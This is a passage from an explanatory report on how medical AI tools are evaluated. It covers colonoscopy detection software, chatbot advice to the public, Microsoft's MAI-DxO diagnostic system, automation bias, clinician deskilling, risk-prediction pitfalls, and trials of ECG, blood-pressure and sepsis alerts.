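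The extra adenomas are also mostly tiny, often 5 mm or less, and few adenomas of that size ever become cancer. Large and small adenomas count equally toward the detection rate. A Spanish trial by Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues (2023), *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias*, instead counted patients with advanced growths, meaning those that are already cancer or are the most likely to become it. Among 3,213 people with a positive stool test, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of those examined with the software and 34.6% of those examined without it. Finding the extra adenomas could still help some patients, since some small adenomas progress, but the benefit per adenoma is probably much smaller than the observational relationship implies.

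Finding extra small adenomas can also lead to more frequent colonoscopies, because guidelines set the date of a patient's next one partly by how many adenomas the doctor found. Each further colonoscopy requires another bowel preparation and carries a small risk of bleeding or perforation.

No trial has followed enough patients for long enough to count the cancers prevented, so guideline panels have relied on modelling. A simulation prepared for panels in 2025 estimated that, over ten years, using the software would prevent about 11 bowel cancers and 2 deaths per 10,000 people screened. It would also lead to more than 600 extra follow-up colonoscopies, or nearly 60 for each cancer prevented. These estimates depend on an assumption about how much cancer risk the extra adenomas carry. If the true risk is half the assumed risk, the benefit roughly halves, but the number of extra colonoscopies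 stays the same.

Three panels considered largely the same evidence in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The *BMJ*'s Rapid Recommendations panel suggested that doctors not use the software routinely. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour. None of them disputed that the software finds more adenomas, but they differed over whether a small and uncertain reduction in cancer is worth the extra procedures. On the model's figures, using the software prevents roughly one bowel cancer for every 900 patients and leads to about one extra colonoscopy for every 16.

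## Does accurate output change what people decide?

Colonoscopy software marks a possible growth on the screen, but the doctor decides whether it is real and whether to remove it. Most health AI tools depend on a person in this way, so evaluators need to distinguish three quantities. Standalone accuracy is how often the tool is right when it works alone. Assisted accuracy is how often a person is right when using the tool. Service performance is how often patients end up with the right care, which also depends on waiting times, further tests and treatment. Developers mostly report standalone accuracy, which they can measure on stored cases.

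A large rise in standalone accuracy may leave the other two unchanged. Suppose doctors at a hospital already use an AI tool to help detect a serious disease. Without it, they recognise 70 of every 100 patients who have the disease. The developer then releases a more sensitive version, but it also raises more false alarms, so the doctors trust it less.

| Per 100 patients with the disease | Old version | New version |
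|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool alone | 80 | 90 |
| Flagged by the tool but missed by an unaided doctor | 18 | 24 |
| Share of those flags that doctors accept | One in three | One in four |
| Recognised by doctors with the tool | 76 | 76 |
| Treated in time | 57 | 57 |

With either version, doctors recognise 6 patients they would otherwise have missed, so the new software helps no more patients than the old one. One in four recognised patients then waits too long for a confirmatory scan, which leaves 57 treated in time. Halving the number of patients delayed would allow nine or ten more to be treated in time.

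Real studies have found similar gaps. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, doctors who could consult the model did far worse than the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone.

### Members of the public using chatbots

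Bean and colleagues tested whether the same gap appears when patients, rather than doctors, use the tool. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

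The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | About 43% |

People did significantly worse at naming a relevant condition with a chatbot than without one. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which corresponds to a control group score of at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

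The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with users. Users often left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

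Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many users left it out of their answer. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Choosing the right course of action probably matters more for health than naming the condition, because someone who calls an ambulance for a haemorrhage will get help whatever they think is wrong. The chatbots' standalone advice on what to do was not very accurate, so if every user had followed it exactly, the score would have risen only from about 43% to 56%. Better communication would therefore have improved users' choice of action much less than their naming of conditions.

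The participants were not ill and knew that nothing depended on their answers. The chatbots also date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Current chatbots may ask better questions, which would address one cause of the gap, but higher exam scores would not be good evidence that they do. For some scenarios, the chatbots scored above 80% on matching questions from a medical licensing benchmark, while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly.

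### MAI-DxO and simulated cases

Microsoft has tested a system that asks its own questions, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It directs a language model to play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as ranking the likely diagnoses, choosing tests, challenging the leading theory and limiting costs. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the results appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

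EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores from a test that used 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

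Physicians working alone and without references scored 22% on the hard cases, so the size of MAI-DxO's lead depends partly on what physicians are allowed to consult. Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, who would normally take over such cases.

In the simulation from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the doctor or AI system begins with a two- or three-sentence summary of a hard case, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong choice. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.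 Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

This test is harder and more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. It can show whether a system has the knowledge to reach a diagnosis, requests useful evidence and avoids needless tests. Researchers can compare systems on identical cases without putting patients at risk, and can include diseases so rare that a single hospital might not see a case for years. A system that failed this test would probably also fail in a hospital.

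Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one, because none of the patients in the hard cases were healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that always suggests an unusual diagnosis would do well on such cases but might lead to biopsies for many ordinary patients. The emergency cases are closer to daily practice, but they come from a database of admissions, which probably includes few people with nothing seriously wrong.

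The gatekeeper also reveals information more readily than most patients. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A direct question from MAI-DxO led the gatekeeper to confirm this from the file, and the system reached the diagnosis at an estimated cost of $795. The same language model without the panel ordered a brain scan and other tests, at an estimated $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The question was a good one, but a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser.

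Bean and colleagues found direct evidence that simulated patients can mislead evaluators when they repeated their experiment with a language model in place of each human participant. The simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human users, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it. These simulated users played laypeople, whereas the gatekeeper in the MAI-DxO evaluation answers in clinical language from a complete file, so the gap between simulation and practice could be larger or smaller for MAI-DxO.

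Real records avoid some of these problems. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model cases, including some from actual emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly identified a patient's history of lupus as the likely cause of heart inflammation. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study could not show whether the model would have changed their care.

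Both *Science* studies therefore provide strong evidence of standalone accuracy, but they don't show how often doctors would change a decision after seeing the system's answer, or whether doctors would change the right ones.

### Ignored alerts and wrong advice

Assisted accuracy depends on what people do when they and the tool disagree. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, it is roughly

$$\text{Assisted accuracy} = D + rR - wW$$

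| Symbol | Meaning | New version in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| D | Cases the unaided person gets right | 70 |
| R | Cases where the tool is right and the unaided person is wrong | 24 |
| W | Cases where the tool is wrong and the unaided person is right | 4 |
| r | Share of R in which the person accepts the tool's answer | One in four |
| w | Share of W in which the person accepts the tool's answer | None |

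The result is 70 + 6 − 0 = 76 patients recognised. If doctors always followed the tool, they would recognise 90, the same as the tool alone. If they accepted its answer only when it was right, they would recognise 94, more than either could alone.

When staff ignore alerts, r is low. The surgeons who kept operating despite accurate PET scans are an example from an older technology. Ignoring an alert is often understandable, because most alerts about uncommon events are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ward patients are developing sepsis, and an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It fires for 16 of those 20 patients and for 98 others, so six out of seven alerts are false. If staff act on half of all alerts, they reach 8 of the 20 patients. Lowering the threshold might raise sensitivity to 90% and reduce specificity to 80%, which gives 18 true alerts and 196 false ones. If staff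 then act on only 40% of alerts, they reach about 7 patients, fewer than at the less sensitive setting.

Management can change how staff respond, as it did when Kenyan clinics coached clinicians to act on warnings from a tool called AI Consult. But persuading people to follow a tool more often usually raises w as well as r.

A high w means that people accept wrong advice they would have rejected on their own, which researchers call automation bias. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI suggestion was wrong or when the AI missed a cancer. A missed cancer is particularly hard to guard against because the absence of a mark reassures the reader and gives them no claim to check. In the invented hospital, doctors would recognise 72 patients if they dropped every diagnosis the new version failed to flag and still accepted only a quarter of its useful flags.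 That is almost the same number as with no tool.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another study that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. These studies were small or used artificial reading sessions. Researchers also have to include many wrong suggestions to measure their effect, so these experiments estimate how often people accept a wrong suggestion, but not how many patients this would harm in practice. It may help to have clinicians form an opinion before they see the tool's answer, as MASAI's reading procedure partly did.

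### Loss of skill

If clinicians rely on a tool for long enough, it could also reduce D, the number of cases they get right unaided. They would then make more errors when the tool was unavailable and be less able to notice its mistakes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without detection software before and after they began using it regularly. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

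A 6-point fall in detection with the software off would be serious, because the pooled trials of colonoscopy software found a gain of about 8 points with it on. Doctors would need to use the software in at least about 43% of colonoscopies to keep their average detection rate where it was.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed over the same months could have contributed, such as the doctors' workload or their patients' symptoms. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The Hospitalist reports that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers were surprised that such skilled doctors were affected. It also reports that the fall was larger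 in centres with higher initial detection rates. Chance could explain this pattern, since a centre with an unusually good period before the software arrived would tend to fall back anyway. The adenoma detection rate is also a proxy, and doctors who missed only tiny adenomas might have done little harm.

A later study in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software, and counted those in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

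| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before. The lack of change may hide a small loss, because trainees would normally improve over the more than three years the study ran. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points. The Norwegian measure would also miss any decline in finding adenomas smaller than 5 mm. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other, but together they make a large and general loss of skill less likely than the Polish result alone suggested.

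In the Norwegian results, experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, although randomised trials had shown clear gains in adenoma detection. This may be partly because many of the extra adenomas in those trials were smaller than 5 mm.

### Evidence short of an outcome trial

Evaluators can test whether a tool improves decisions without waiting for patients' outcomes. In a reader study, clinicians assess the same cases with and without the tool, ideally weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. The cases should include a realistic proportion of healthy people, and the researchers should report separately on cases where the tool was wrong, since an overall average can hide how clinicians performed on them. However, clinicians in these studies know that no patient depends on their decisions, and they work without the interruptions of a ward. For chatbots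 that advise the public, Bean and colleagues recommend an equivalent test with real users before release.

Silent running followed by live use can show whether a similar effect occurs in practice. During the silent stage, evaluators count how often the tool and the clinicians disagree and which is right, which gives R and W. Once clinicians can see the output, evaluators check how many of the clinicians' earlier errors disappear and whether new ones appear. Other changes in the hospital could produce the same pattern, so the comparison is stronger if wards switch to live use at different, randomly chosen times. Microsoft's next study of MAI-DxO, at Beth Israel Deaconess, resembles the silent stage. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the system while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study would replace the gatekeeper with real patients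 but would not show what physicians do with the system's answers.

The most direct evidence is a log of what each clinician decided before and after seeing the tool's output. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 patients, the clinician and the tool disagreed about 100.

| | Clinician switched | Clinician did not switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right, clinician wrong at first | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Clinician right at first, tool wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |

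Per 1,000 patients, the tool changed 36 decisions, of which 24 were improvements and 12 were new mistakes, for a net gain of 12 correct decisions. A developer could truthfully report only the 36 changes. Clinicians accepted 40% of the tool's correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, which suggests that they could barely tell the two apart. Making them follow the tool every time would raise the net gain to 20, but it would also turn 28 more correct decisions into mistakes.

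To produce such a table, reviewers need to establish the correct answer only for the 100 disagreements, because the tool's output gave clinicians no reason to change their decisions for the other 900 patients. Reviewers should judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the tool. As in any before-after study, careless initial decisions would make the tool look more useful than it is. Evaluators can check for this by randomly hiding the output for some patients and comparing the decisions clinicians then make with the initial decisions in the log.

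## Does an accurate risk prediction lead to better care?

When software marks a tumour on a scan, a biopsy can show whether it was right, and doctors usually know how to treat the disease. Many hospital tools instead estimate the chance of a future event, such as death within 90 days or a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Even if the estimate is accurate, a doctor can't learn from it what would lower the risk, or whether anything would.

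### Risk and treatability

A risk model estimates how often patients with certain features had poor outcomes under the care they received. A doctor deciding who should get extra care needs to know how much that care would change each patient's risk, which can be very different from the risk itself.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and enough staff to give 200 of them extra care. The invented figures below divide the patients by their risk of death and by whether extra care would help them.

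| | Extra care helps | Extra care doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (40% die without it) | 50 patients; 20% die with it; 10 deaths averted | 150 patients; 40% die with it; no deaths averted |
| Low risk (10% die without it) | 150 patients; 2% die with it; 12 deaths averted | 650 patients; 10% die with it; no deaths averted |

Extra care might help a high-risk patient who has an unnoticed infection but not one who has advanced cancer. Extra care would avert 10 deaths if it went to the 200 high-risk patients picked out by a risk model, and 22 if it went to the 200 treatable patients picked out by another tool. But an evaluator who judged both tools by how well they predict death would wrongly choose the risk model, because its AUC is 0.68 and the other tool's is 0.51, barely better than guessing.

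Risk is a better guide to who will benefit when treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the patients at highest risk then gain the most. Doctors rely on roughly that assumption when they prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. The assumption is less plausible for a general ward alert, since the patients most likely to die have many different illnesses and need different kinds of extra care.

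Developers can try to estimate the gain from existing records. Joshi and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation, in which researchers use past decisions and outcomes to estimate what would have happened if doctors had acted on the model. The method has to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others, and Joshi and colleagues warn that its assumptions may not hold in practice.

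### Self-fulfilling predictions

Doctors can also use a risk prediction to decide whom not to treat. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that a model used this way can harm patients and still distinguish those who die from those who survive.

Suppose a hospital gives the same demanding treatment to 200 patients with a severe illness. Of the 100 who have a certain risk factor, 60 die, and of the 100 who don't, 20 die. A developer trains a model on these records, and it learns to flag patients with the risk factor. Doctors decide that treatment is futile for flagged patients and stop offering it. But the treatment had been saving some of them, and without it 90 of the next 100 flagged patients die. An evaluator checks the model against the new records and finds that flagged patients did very badly, as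 predicted.

The table compares this with a hospital where doctors respond to the same flag by adding a treatment that works.

| | Deaths among 100 flagged patients | Deaths among 100 other patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors see the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Doctors withhold treatment from flagged patients | 90 | 20 | 0.85 |
| Doctors add an effective treatment for flagged patients | 30 | 20 | 0.57 |

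The model's AUC rises when using the model causes 30 deaths and falls when using it prevents 30. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful version and withdraw the helpful one.

The model predicted 60 deaths among the flagged patients and 90 occurred, so its poor calibration gives some warning. However, developers often respond to poor calibration by retraining on recent data. The retrained model would put the flagged patients' risk at 90%, making treatment look even more futile. Good calibration isn't reassuring either, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model that stays well calibrated after deployment hasn't changed the outcomes it predicts, which makes it useless for decisions.

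The FDA's good-practice principles for machine learning include monitoring the performance of deployed models, but Joshi and colleagues argue that this is not enough without attention to patients' outcomes. In the invented hospital, even a count of deaths would be misleading if patients had become sicker over the same period. The clearest check is to keep using the old procedure for some randomly chosen patients or wards and compare deaths between the two groups.

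### What net benefit assumes

Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006, scores a model by its net benefit:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients. The threshold, pₜ, is the risk at which a doctor thinks treatment is only just worthwhile. At a threshold of 10%, the doctor would accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

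The sepsis alert in the previous section's example fired for 16 of the 20 patients who were developing sepsis and for 98 others, out of 1,000. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is

$$\frac{16}{1000} - \frac{98}{1000}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.005$$

That is equivalent to finding about 5 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The alert looks better than treating nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or treating all 1,000 patients, which has a net benefit of about −0.089.

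Net benefit accounts for the treatment effect only through the threshold. Suppose the doctors chose 10% because they believe that prompt treatment lowers the chance of death by 9 percentage points in a patient with sepsis and raises it by 1 point in a patient without. If they are right and act on every alert, the alerts avert 16 × 0.09 − 98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5 deaths per 1,000 patients. If treatment lowers the chance of death by only 3 points in patients with sepsis, the alerts instead cause about 0.5 deaths per 1,000. The net benefit at a threshold of 10% is the same in both cases. With the smaller effect, the doctors should have used a threshold of 25%, where the net benefit is negative, but they would need evidence about the treatment to know that.

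Net benefit also gives every true positive the same value. In the example of the hospital that could give 200 patients extra care, the risk model has a net benefit of about 0.067 at a 10% threshold. The tool that finds treatable patients scores about 0.017, although using it averts more than twice as many deaths.

### Electrocardiogram alerts

A trial in Taiwan tested whether alerting physicians to a patient's risk of death could prevent deaths. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used software that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG) to estimate a patient's risk of dying. They randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients, treated by 39 physicians, to have the alert switched on or to receive usual care. The software alerted the physician if the patient's score was higher than 95% of the general population's, and about 10%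 of patients scored that high. According to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, the message warned of a high risk of death and asked the physician to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions".

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so patients in the alert group died at about 83% of the control group's rate. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). In *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, Topol put the benefit for these high-risk patients at 7 lives saved per 100. He had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI, and none had mortality as its primary outcome.

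Because the trial was randomised, this result is much stronger evidence of benefit than any AUC. It also shows that an alert can help even if many of the flagged patients are untreatable. In the control group, high scores predicted deaths from cancer as well as from heart attacks and sepsis, and closer attention in hospital would rarely prevent a death from advanced cancer.

Lin and colleagues say it is not yet known exactly how the alert reduced deaths. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group, and Topol reports that the alert typically led to a transfer to an intensive care unit. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. With about 800 high-risk patients in each group, that is about 18 fewer cardiac deaths, compared with about 56 fewer deaths from all causes based on Topol's figure. Roughly two-thirds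 of the reduction would therefore have come from causes other than heart disease. Closer monitoring could explain that, if it helped staff notice bleeding, infection and breathing problems sooner.

Chance may also have exaggerated the effect. The upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.99, just below the value of 1 that would mean no effect, and trials that narrowly reach significance tend to overestimate the benefit. The reduction in cardiac deaths is based on one or two deaths in the alert group. The two groups also shared physicians and intensive-care beds, so giving one patient a bed because of an alert might have kept another patient out. Several investigators could profit from the software if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use it.

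Later trials have mostly tested ECG alerts for particular diseases. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an alert for low ejection fraction in 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese academic hospital. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and a low one indicates a weakened heart. With the alert, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients, against 1.1% without it. They did not order more heart ultrasounds overall, but among high-risk patients a larger share of the scans found a low ejection fraction (34.2% with the alert, 20.2% without).

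Deaths within 30 days were almost the same with the alert (4.3%) as without it (4.5%), with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). This is compatible with the earlier trial's result, because the software predicted something else and 30 days is probably too short for heart-failure treatment to affect mortality much. But it shows that diagnoses can increase without deaths falling over the same period. The increase in diagnoses is also uncertain, because the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rated the trial at high risk of bias on the grounds that the investigators had changed the primary outcome's definition and the length of follow-up from those they had registered.

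An alert can also direct doctors to a specific urgent treatment. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) describes a Taiwanese trial of 43,234 patients in which software looked for a type of heart attack that doctors treat by reopening a blocked artery with a balloon. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to balloon was 82 minutes with the alert and 96 without. Because the software looked for a treatable disease, it is much easier to see how the alert could help patients than in the mortality trial, although time to balloon is a process measure.

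None of these later trials repeated the mortality result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* searched for studies up to the end of May 2026 and found only one randomised trial with mortality as the primary outcome, the 2024 trial.

### Software that predicts low blood pressure during surgery

Anaesthetists try to keep a patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, above about 65 mmHg. Patients whose pressure falls below this during surgery are more likely to have kidney injury, heart damage and other complications afterwards. The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the shape of the pressure wave and warns of a fall minutes before it happens, so the anaesthetist can give fluids or drugs early.

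The software seems to reduce the time patients spend with low blood pressure. Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, pooled eight randomised trials in abdominal surgery. Patients whose anaesthetists used the software spent about 20 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg, but they did not have significantly fewer complications (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.46) or significantly less kidney injury (0.85, 0.64 to 1.13).

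However, these results come largely from different patients. The pressure figures cover 617 patients and the complication figures cover 1,310. Most of the 1,310 were in one trial that did not record pressure during surgery. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial, which included 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients with the software and 7.0% without it, and complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% and 29.7%, respectively. Without pressure readings, nobody can tell whether the software failed to prevent low pressure in these patients or prevented it without helping them. The investigators also had no data on how often anaesthetists followed the protocol.

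A smaller trial in lung surgery measured both low blood pressure and kidney injury. *Year in Review 2025* reports that patients in the software group had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group. These numbers are too small to show either benefit or harm.

The best evidence on whether preventing low blood pressure helps comes from larger trials that did not use this software. *Intensive vs Conventional Intraoperative Blood Pressure Management on Cardiovascular Events* (2025) reports BP-CARES, a Chinese trial that compared a target of at least 80 mmHg with a lower, conventional target. *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (Kant, Veelo and colleagues, 2025) reports PRETREAT, a Dutch trial in which a model estimated each patient's risk of low blood pressure before the operation. For patients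 in the intervention group, anaesthetists then aimed for at least 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, with the highest target for those at highest risk.

| | BP-CARES | PRETREAT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,477 | 3,247 |
| Low pressure, higher targets against usual care | Median of 1 minute against 8 | 28.5 against 70.6 mmHg·min |
| Main outcome, higher targets against usual care | Cardiovascular complications or death within 30 days: 14.5% against 13.6% | Disability score at six months: 17.7 against 18.2 out of 100 |

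The PRETREAT blood pressure figures come from a summary by Critical Care Reviews and combine the depth and length of each fall below the limit. Ten minutes at 60 mmHg, which is 5 mmHg below the limit, counts as 50 mmHg·min. Higher targets cut this exposure by more than half, but patients' disability scores differed by only 0.5 points (95% credible interval from 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse). The investigators had set 5 points beforehand as the smallest worthwhile difference, and they stopped the trial early because further recruitment was very unlikely to show a difference that large. Almost 30% of patients had no disability score at six months, so a small effect remains possible.

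Other trials have mostly found similar results. IMPROVE-multi, which set individual targets for patients having major abdominal surgery, also found no improvement. ReachMD describes a 2026 meta-analysis in which higher targets made little or no difference to kidney injury (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06) or early deaths (1.00, 0.75 to 1.34). However, INPRESS, a 2017 trial in high-risk patients, found less organ dysfunction when anaesthetists set targets relative to each patient's usual blood pressure.

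In most of these trials, patients spent less time at low pressure but did not have fewer complications. One likely reason is that frailty and difficult operations cause both low pressure and complications, so raising the pressure does not address the main cause. In an editorial quoted by the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025), Legrand and colleagues argue that researchers should look for "the true drivers of perioperative risk". The treatment may also cause separate harm, as the heart drugs in CAST did. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of aortic surgery, found that patients in the software group spent more time with high blood pressure, possibly because anaesthetists treated false alarms.

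The trials may also have treated the wrong patients. PRETREAT gave the highest blood pressure targets to the patients most likely to have low pressure, but these are not necessarily the patients it harms most. *Causal Effect and Personalization of Intraoperative Hypotension Burden*, a 2026 study of 2,726 operations, tried to estimate the harm directly. It found an association between low pressure and kidney injury that was consistent with a causal effect, and suggested that routine data from before surgery could identify the patients who would benefit most from avoiding low pressure. That benefit is a better target for prediction than the risk of low pressure. However, the study was observational, and earlier observational studies had also suggested a benefit that PRETREAT and BP-CARES did not find. The researchers propose a trial of targets based on their estimates.

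It is also uncertain whether the software is more useful than a simple alarm. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, by Mulder, Florax and colleagues, is a protocol for a randomised trial comparing the two. The trial measures low blood pressure, so even if the software clearly outperformed the alarm, the result would not show whether patients recover better.

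### Sepsis alerts and who answers them

A well-known 2022 study of a sepsis alert, by Adams and colleagues, appeared to show a large effect on survival. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals and asked a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that patients' risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

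All of these patients had an alert, and the study compared those whose alerts clinicians answered quickly with those whose alerts they answered late or not at all. Clinicians do not answer alerts at random. They may respond faster when the signs of sepsis are obvious or when the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival even if the software had no effect.

Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis and answering the alert has no effect on any of them. Half have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death. The other half have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 20% risk.

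| | Answered promptly | Not answered promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with obvious symptoms | 400 | 100 |
| Patients with confusing symptoms | 150 | 350 |
| Deaths | 70 of 550 | 80 of 450 |
| Death rate | 12.7% | 17.8% |

Patients whose alerts were answered promptly have a death rate 5 percentage points lower, even though the alerts had no effect. Statistical adjustment removes this gap only if the records show which patients had confusing symptoms. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Clinicians may respond faster to the patients who look most ill, and the comparison would then hide a real benefit.

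Even if prompt treatment did save lives in the TREWS study, the alert may not have been the reason treatment was prompt. A doctor who confirmed an alert within minutes may already have suspected sepsis and been about to prescribe antibiotics. To measure the alert's effect, investigators need a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors never saw an alert.

A trial in English general practice shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues describe how a model identified people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and investigators offered them a diagnostic test. Among those who took the test, 9.41% had an arrhythmia diagnosed, compared with 4.93% of high-risk people under usual care. Among everyone at high risk in the intervention group, tested or not, the rate was 5.63%, and the difference from usual care could easily be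 due to chance. Testing may have caused some of the apparent doubling, but people who accept a test can differ from those who decline it, so only comparing the whole groups keeps the benefit of random assignment.

Researchers still use the weaker comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, published in 2026, followed 2,906 hospital admissions that triggered an alert. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of admissions where staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours (about 15 arrests) and in 2.07% of the rest (about 31). Staff chose which patients to reassess, so the difference may not be due to their response.

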